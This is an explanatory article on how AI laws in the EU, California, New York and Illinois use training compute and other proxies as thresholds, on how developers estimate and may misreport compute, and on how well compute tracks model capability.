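# Proxy Estimates in AI Regulation: Training Compute, Parameter Counts, Energy Figures and the Incentive to Misreport

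## Why regulators use proxies, and which ones the law now contains

Several governments now regulate advanced artificial intelligence by proxy. They attach legal duties to a quantity that developers can report, because officials cannot observe what they are worried about. The most common proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Other rules use the model's size, the developer's revenue or the energy the model consumes.

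The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for risk. Its strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Regulators have no instrument that measures this risk directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore belongs in the systemic-risk class, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, such as additions and multiplications. The company counts these operations itself and must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the notification must include the information that demonstrates the crossing.

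A used-car sale works in much the same way. The buyer wants to know how worn the engine is but cannot take it apart, so they look at the mileage instead. Wear is the *target quantity* and mileage is the *proxy*. An odometer normally measures mileage, but if it broke two years ago and the seller calculates the missing miles from fuel receipts, the result is an *estimate*. *Validity* is how well mileage tracks wear. *Accuracy* is how close the seller's figure is to the miles the car really covered. *Verifiability* is whether anyone other than the seller can check the figure, for instance from garage records.

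Whether a proxy is valid and whether a reported figure is accurate are separate questions. If mileage predicts wear very well but a seller has wound the odometer back by 50,000 miles, the proxy is valid and the figure is wrong. If the odometer is right but the car went three years without an oil change, the figure is accurate but a poor guide to the engine's condition. The first problem calls for a tamper-proof odometer and the second for a better theory of engine wear. Arguments about AI thresholds often confuse the two problems. Finding a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't show whether developers count honestly, and an auditor who confirms a developer's count still hasn't shown that the count matters.

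### What the numbers count

A large language model is essentially a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, which the American statutes call model weights. Training sets their values. Developers measure the training text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each token of an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the next predictions slightly more accurate. Later stages turn the model into something people can use. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards good results, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

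Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Every token passes through the model's parameters, so the total rises with both the amount of text and the size of the model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, corresponds to the car's speed. A chip that performed a steady 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

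There is less agreement on which operations to count than on the unit. According to the same article, published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and later refinements. The laws count more than that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU figure is also cumulative and has its own calculation rules.

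### Why regulators do not measure the danger itself

The harms these laws aim at are rare and severe. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of these forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Motor insurers can price risk from millions of past claims, but regulators have no such record for these events and could compile one only after the disasters had happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study commissioned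 by Governor Gavin Newsom, therefore argues that evidence for policy should include prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm.

Regulators could test models directly instead, and the laws do rely on tests at later stages, but tests have several drawbacks as a way of deciding whom to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that evaluations may miss new capabilities in models trained at greater scale. Testing also takes skilled people, and public bodies have few of them. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers over AI models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit of that size needs a way to choose which models to test that takes little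 work.

Timing may matter even more. By the time there is a finished model to test, the developer has spent the money and may have been using the model internally for months. Companies want to know beforehand which rules will bind them, and regulators want some duties to apply early. SB 53 therefore covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. At that point there is nothing to test, but the developer has a compute budget. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines say that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can forecast that it will cross the threshold.

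*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists other reasons to use compute: more of it generally goes with better performance, no developer can train without it, it is an objective number, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Verification is the weakest of these reasons under current law, because outsiders may not have the figure they would need to check, and no American state requires anyone to give it to them.

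### The rules as of December 2026

President Biden set the first working compute threshold in an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order on taking office. California's legislature passed a compute-based bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The thresholds now in law are those of the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

The EU has two training-compute thresholds. The AI Act itself sets the higher one, 10^25 FLOP. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 to explain which models are "general-purpose". According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose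 AI models* page says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk class without relying on the 10^25 threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the factors for that decision: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set (for example in tokens), the compute or a proxy for it such as estimated cost, training time or energy use, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, adds the number of business and end users. Providers of general-purpose models also record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, which EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, lists as Annex XI.

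The EU amended the Act in 2026, chiefly to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, records that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the rules for models remain in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated this October, states that these rules have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

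The three American laws share one template. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) added California's definitions to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls SB 315's thresholds "materially identical" to those of the other two laws. The Illinois duties below follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, which is the version that one chamber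 passed and sent to the other.

| Rule | Proxy and threshold | Target quantity | Who produces the number | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act (applied since August 2025, not binding) | Training compute above 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Generality of the model | The provider | Documentation and transparency duties |
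| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 (in force) | Cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP | High-impact capabilities and systemic risk | The provider, which sends supporting information to the Commission | Notification within two weeks; extra duties to assess and reduce risk |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (in force) | Parameters, data, compute or its stand-ins, modalities, users; the Commission weighs them together | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models in the class above | Largely the provider; the Commission does the weighing | Designation as a model with systemic risk |
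| EU AI Act, Annex XI (in force) | Energy consumption, known or estimated; no threshold | Environmental impact | The provider | Nothing further; the figure goes into the technical documentation |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Training compute above 10^26 operations; for "large" developers, also revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risk | The developer, for its own use | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk summaries |
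| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Catastrophic risk | The developer, for its own use | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement from large developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Catastrophic risk | The developer, for its own use | Similar duties, a disclosure statement, and yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

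The biggest difference between the EU and the three states is in what a company must tell the regulator about its compute. In the EU, it must back its notification with evidence. In the three states, the compute figure determines who is covered, but no provision requires the developer to disclose it. The transparency report under SB 53 covers the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and restrictions on use, and ways to contact the company. New York and Illinois will also require each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement identifying the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact persons. By filing one, a developer concedes that it has a model above 10^26 operations. If a developer files nothing, the state cannot tell from the paperwork whether it is below the threshold or counted compute differently.

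The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act may prescribe what the disclosure statement contains and may consider further reporting requirements. It could therefore ask for the compute figure without a new law.

### California's criteria for a good definition

California's legislature doubted that its definitions would last, so *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether to change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the department took public comments for it until the start of June 2026.

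The section lists considerations for the department to weigh. Some are routine, such as consistency with federal and international standards and consultation with industry, academics and the open-source community. The rest describe what makes a regulatory definition usable. A person should be able to determine easily whether the definition covers them before they begin to train or deploy a model, and parties other than the developer should be able to verify that determination.

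Training compute does well on the first criterion, since developers book their chips in advance. But California's broad count includes later training, so a model can finish pretraining below 10^26 and cross that threshold months later through reinforcement learning that nobody had planned at the outset. Revenue does even better, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Capability tests do badly because they need a model to test.

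A single number is simpler to apply than a judgement, as the Commission's guidelines show. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) pointed out that a model below 10^23 may still count as general-purpose, and one above it may not, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined. That flexibility may well produce better classifications, but it also means that a company cannot be certain of its status from arithmetic alone.

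In practice, compute looks worst on external verifiability. The developer holds the records of a training run, sometimes along with a cloud company, so an outsider trying to confirm that a run stayed under 10^26 operations starts with neither the records nor a declared figure to compare them with. If the department takes this criterion seriously, it has a reason to recommend disclosure of the compute figure, even if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

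None of these criteria is about validity, which the section addresses indirectly elsewhere by saying that the definition of "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Being at the frontier is not the same as being dangerous. The legislature evidently knew this, since it acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The EU text addresses validity more directly, in a recital under which thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

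The European demand is in tension with the Californian ones. Before training, a developer can know only inputs, such as chips, data and money. Capability and danger are outputs, and a validity claim is a claim that the inputs are linked to them. The earlier a rule has to be applied, the more it depends on that link.

### Triggers and verdicts

How much an invalid or inaccurate number matters depends on how it is used. When a car's service light comes on at 10,000 miles, mileage is a *trigger* for a closer look, which can correct it, since the mechanic may find nothing wrong. When a warranty ends at 60,000 miles whatever the state of the engine, mileage is a *verdict* that settles the matter. The owner of a car at 61,000 miles then has a reason to tamper with the odometer that the owner with the service light mostly lacks.

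*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as "a filter" that selects models for further scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as its value. In regulating what a developer may build or sell, the laws in the table follow this advice. None of them bans a model or clears it as safe because of its compute. Crossing a threshold instead creates duties to assess, document, publish and report.

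The thresholds differ in how strictly they determine whom the law covers. The EU's 10^23 threshold is only an indication, so a speech-transcription model may exceed it and still fall outside the rules because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. The 10^25 threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page notes that providers may present arguments against that classification along with their notification. The American 10^26 threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. In California, a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations therefore counts as a frontier model even if its developer argues that it is harmless.

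The same firmness is more troubling for models below the threshold. A threshold works as a filter only if regulators have another way to reach the models it misses. The EU has one, at least on paper. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, even if nobody notified it of the model. The state laws contain no equivalent. SB 53 imposes no duties for a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, however capable it is, and merely encourages its developer to report serious incidents. The American threshold therefore settles the matter for a model just below it, and the developer alone applies the threshold, using a figure that it need not show to anyone.

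The laws also differ in how a badly set threshold can be corrected. The Commission may amend the EU thresholds by delegated act to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature. In New York and Illinois, recommendations will come in annual reports, with New York's first due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

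## How developers calculate the training compute they report

Developers nearly always estimate training compute, either from records of the chips they used or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The American laws list the stages of training to count but don't prescribe a method. The EU provides instructions in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 threshold.

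The annex sets out two methods and lets providers use either, or any other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined the same two methods and recommended rules that differ from the Commission's in several places.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the time each ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H), and the average share of that peak they reached (U). Most training chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), so developers often give N × L as a single figure, converted to GPU-hours.

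As an example, the Commission estimates the training compute of Model B, an image generator with a billion parameters. According to the developer's published description, training took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or 7.2 × 10^8 GPU-seconds. The Commission takes each chip's peak speed to be 300 TFLOP per second, or 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 2.16 × 10^23 operations. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives about 1.08 × 10^23, and rounds this to 10^23.

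The 50% utilisation figure is a guess, and the model's legal status depends on it. At 30% utilisation, the same GPU-hours give about 6.5 × 10^22, well below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The total reaches the threshold at about 46%. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60%, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and some calculations cannot start until others finish. That range puts Model B's total between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23. The developer should be able to tell from its own logs which side of the threshold the model falls on, but an outsider with only the published GPU-hours can't.

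Developers can also use the wrong peak speed, because a chip's peak depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. An Nvidia H100 performs close to 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Suppose a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and its chips reach 40% of their 8-bit peak. If it mistakenly puts the 16-bit peak into the formula, it reports about half the true figure.

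The method is convenient because it captures everything the chips did, however unusual the training technique. For the same reason, it can't separate operations that count under the law from those that don't. It also misses any work done on someone else's hardware, such as generating text that the developer bought from another company's model.

### Counting from the model

The architecture method ignores the chips. For many language models it comes down to this approximation:

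C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 6 is the number of operations that training performs for each parameter on each token. Two of these operations come from the *forward pass*, in which the model processes a token to make a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the *backward pass*, which works out how to adjust the parameters. It uses two operations per parameter to carry the prediction error back through the model's layers, and two more to find how much each parameter contributed to the error and add up the results over the batch.

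By the same reasoning, a model that only generates text uses 2 operations per parameter per token, because it needs just the forward pass. Erben and colleagues point out that if a developer freezes some parameters while training the rest, each frozen parameter requires 4 operations per token, because the developer doesn't need to calculate a change to it.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which brings the total to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which would need a little over two months to perform that many operations at 40% utilisation.

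This formula doesn't include utilisation, because a badly run cluster takes longer to process the same training data but performs the same number of operations. A developer that has settled on P and D therefore knows its training compute fairly well before it knows when the run will finish.

The European Commission offers 6 × P × D only for "some dense large language models". A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many of today's largest models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Erben and colleagues would count only the active parameters for these models. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula gives a figure twenty times too high.

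The formula can also underestimate training compute. It omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The Commission treats this computation as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Practically every language model meets this condition, including some that train on documents long enough for the omitted computation to matter. A developer training on very long documents would do better to count the operations directly, which the guidelines also allow.

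Erben and colleagues wrongly suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for models with one-bit parameters. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by an energy saving, but using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations.

### How far the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training of AI models. Their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two is not unusual. Part of that spread probably comes from guessed inputs like Model B's utilisation, so a developer using its own records should see less of it.

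Some of the gap can remain even with perfect records. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them amounts to an extra forward pass, which raises the chips' workload from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. The Commission doesn't require providers to count this repeated work. If a developer uses the total measured on its chips and forgets to subtract the repeated work, its figure may be a third too high.

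Close agreement can be misleading too. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by counting how many tokens the cluster processes per second and comparing the result with the most it could process in theory:

U = (6 × P × tokens per second) ÷ (N × H)

Substituting this into the hardware formula cancels N and H. Tokens per second multiplied by the duration is D, so the result is 6 × P × D. If a developer measures utilisation this way, its two methods will agree because they are the same calculation. An independent check requires a utilisation figure that comes from the chips themselves.

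Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose a developer gets 8.5 × 10^24 from the architecture and 1.2 × 10^25 from the hardware. The geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, just over the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal. Under its guidelines, the developer may rely on the 8.5 × 10^24 alone if it believes that figure is good enough.

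### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's "best judgement", the true figure is within 30% of the reported estimate. It allows this margin because exact figures can be hard to get, particularly before training has finished. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

The margin is 30% of the reported figure, so if a developer reports R, the true value may lie anywhere between 0.7R and 1.3R. If the reported estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the systemic-risk threshold, the true value could be almost 1.3 × 10^25. A reported figure may be up to 23% below the true value or 43% above it.

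None of this changes the threshold, because Article 51 refers to the computation actually used to train the model, and the guidelines can't change the Act. A company that knows it used 1.2 × 10^25 operations has crossed the threshold. The margin helps a company that doesn't know its exact figure. The "best judgement" standard makes this partly a test of honesty. If the Commission later established that the true figure was 1.4 × 10^25, it would still have to ask whether the developer had reason to believe its lower estimate at the time, and the obvious evidence to check would be the developer's documented assumptions.

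A developer whose estimate is just under 10^25 doesn't have to notify the European Commission. The estimate belongs in the model's technical documentation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers computational resources and goes on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Providers of qualifying open-source models below the systemic-risk class don't have to keep this documentation, so for an open model slightly below the threshold, there may be no official document containing the figure.

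Erben and colleagues think errors of about 30% matter little, because compute thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten, and even doubling a figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would only raise it to 4 × 10^25. They also report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, 30% is about two months' growth. Their view seems right for most models, but an error of this size could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold if its compute is close to it. How many models are that close depends partly on whether developers aim to be.

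### Which operations count

A model can have two correct training compute figures under EU rules because the two thresholds define training compute differently. For the 10^23 threshold, the European Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts the cumulative total, which as a general rule means all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

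The Commission considers a complete list impossible because techniques change too quickly, but it specifies how to treat the following cases when calculating the cumulative total. Synthetic data here means training material that a model has generated.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
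| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the researchers learned something | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
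| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave out most of the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a data set, once generated, can help to train any number of models, just as human writing can. They also doubted that an auditor could tell which parts of a data set a model had written, or which model had written them. But a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission compromised by including private synthetic data and excluding public synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to distinguish the public data from everything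 else on the internet.

### Why the definitions matter more than the margin

Some of these choices barely affect the total. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning and other late training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so leaving them out would have mattered more, but the omission would still fall within the 30% margin.

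Private synthetic data can push the total well past the margin. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10, and must count the computation for all 100. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. The developer generates ten tokens for each one it keeps, so if the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training, more than three times as many.

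If a tenth of the training data comes from this process, generation adds an average of 2 operations to the usual 6, and the total rises by a third, which exceeds the 30% margin. If half the training data is synthetic, the total is 2.7 times as high. But if the same data set is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it is not counted, even though the chips did the same work and the model learned the same things.

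The rule on distillation can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a small model takes 2 × 10^24 operations to train on the outputs of a parent the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer reports 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, plus the compute used to generate the outputs if they are private. Including the parent's training would raise the figure to 4 × 10^25, four times the threshold. There are decent reasons to exclude it. One parent may serve hundreds of smaller models, and a developer that pays for access to another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much a parent's training contributes to the smaller model's abilities. The reported figure is accurate under the rules, but it leaves out most of the computation behind those abilities.

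The Commission's wording suggests that a merged model's training compute is the sum of the compute used to train its components. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, the total is 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because combining models tends to pool existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They concede that their rule would let a developer hide compute by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one.

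The most extreme case they describe is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind trained entirely on games it played against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so the total is over 500 times higher if self-play counts. No AI Act threshold would apply to a program that only plays Go, but reinforcement learning on language models has the same structure, since the model must generate attempts before they can be rewarded. Those attempts count toward the 10^25 threshold under the general rule on capabilities. They count toward the 10^23 threshold only if generating them "directly" contributes to updating the parameters. Erben and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero's self-play does, but the Commission's annex doesn't discuss the question.

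Two developers with identical logs could report totals that differ by a factor of two or more without either making an arithmetical mistake. Requiring developers to itemise their totals, with separate lines for pretraining, later training and synthetic data, would help more than tightening the error margin from 30% to 10%, which would not reduce this difference.

### When another company modifies the model

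If the original developer continues to train its model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. If another company does the training, it becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. Like the 10^23 threshold, it is only indicative, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet it at present.

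A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. This usually puts the company at a disadvantage. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that knows the figure can use 2 × 10^25 before it becomes a provider, six times as much as a company that doesn't.

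This rule divides one estimate by another, so their errors compound. If both are off by the permitted 30% in opposite directions, a modification reported at exactly a third of the original's compute could have used anywhere from 18% to 62% of it.

The rule also seems to leave a gap. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and then spends another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If a separate company does the reinforcement learning instead, it uses only 22% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider, and the original developer's model stays at 9 × 10^24. On the arithmetic alone, neither company has to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

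### When the figure goes to the Commission

The European Commission expects companies to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main pretraining run, so the two-week notification deadline can start before training begins. If the estimate is below 10^25, companies must track actual and expected compute during training and for as long as the model is in development or use, and notify the Commission if the total later crosses the threshold.

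Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that a model will cross the threshold. The first figure the Commission sees may therefore be a forecast based on either planned chips and expected utilisation or planned parameters and tokens.

The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. The estimate is less precise than two figures suggest, because the 30% margin around 2.3 × 10^25 runs from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever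 is higher.

The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information about their compliance on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have checked their models against the criteria for both general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

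## How well training compute tracks what a model can do

Even an accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if it tracks what the model can do. It did so fairly well when governments chose their thresholds in 2023 and 2024. The link has weakened since, mostly because developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. As a result, capable models increasingly fall below thresholds that models of similar ability would once have exceeded.

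### Why compute was a reasonable choice

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Their reasons were that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers know it early, and that outsiders can in principle verify it.

The correlation rests on *scaling laws*, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that errors in predicting text fall smoothly as the developer adds parameters and data. Some error always remains, because text is partly unpredictable. If the developer divides its compute (C) sensibly between model size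 and data, their fitted formula implies that the rest shrinks roughly like this:

removable error ∝ C^(−0.15)

Each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the remaining removable error by about 30%, which is why regulators set compute thresholds at powers of ten.

Developers have acted as if they believed these formulas. Erben and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and developers would probably not have paid for that growth if it had not produced better models.

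Cost keeps universities and most small companies below the thresholds. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost nearly $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but nobody has a formula that turns average error into the ability to break into a computer network or help design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, and to update the thresholds and add other metrics over time.

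### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, thought this too generous. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also complained that governments had given no scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26.

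One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with 8 billion. She compared the models by size, but the better model also used less compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, but because the model was so much smaller, this took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fifth of Falcon's total.

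The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hooker's example compares models from different years. Heim and Koessler had in mind models that similar companies build in the same year with similar methods, and among those, the ones with more compute still tend to be better. But a statutory threshold has to work across years. The 10^26 threshold dates from Biden's executive order of October 2023, and California, New York and Illinois will be applying it in 2027. Whether it still works depends on how fast the relationship between compute and capability changes, which people have measured.

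### Better algorithms

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an early example of how dividing a compute budget better between model size and training data can improve a model. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60%.

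Measuring this kind of progress over many years is hard because AI models soon get nearly everything right on any given test, and researchers then move on to a harder one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from many tests. If one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, then B links the two. With enough links, a statistical model can place every AI model and every test on one scale. They found that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale falls about sixfold a year. An earlier study that Ho also led, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute requirement halved roughly every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year.

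Suppose an ability needs 10^26 operations today:

| Time from now | Compute needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | Compute needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, a model trained two years from now will match one that barely counts as a frontier model in California today, using compute well below even the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At the threefold rate, the later model's compute will still be just above the EU threshold.

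Sixfold may be at the high end, partly because the estimate depends on which models are included. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used far more compute than their abilities required, so almost any later model looks efficient next to them. Leaving them out would probably bring the rate closer to the older one. Savings may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique might save 10% on a run of 10^20 operations and a factor of four on a run of 10^25. If many improvements work like this, a gain measured on the largest runs will be smaller for a developer training at 3 × 10^24.

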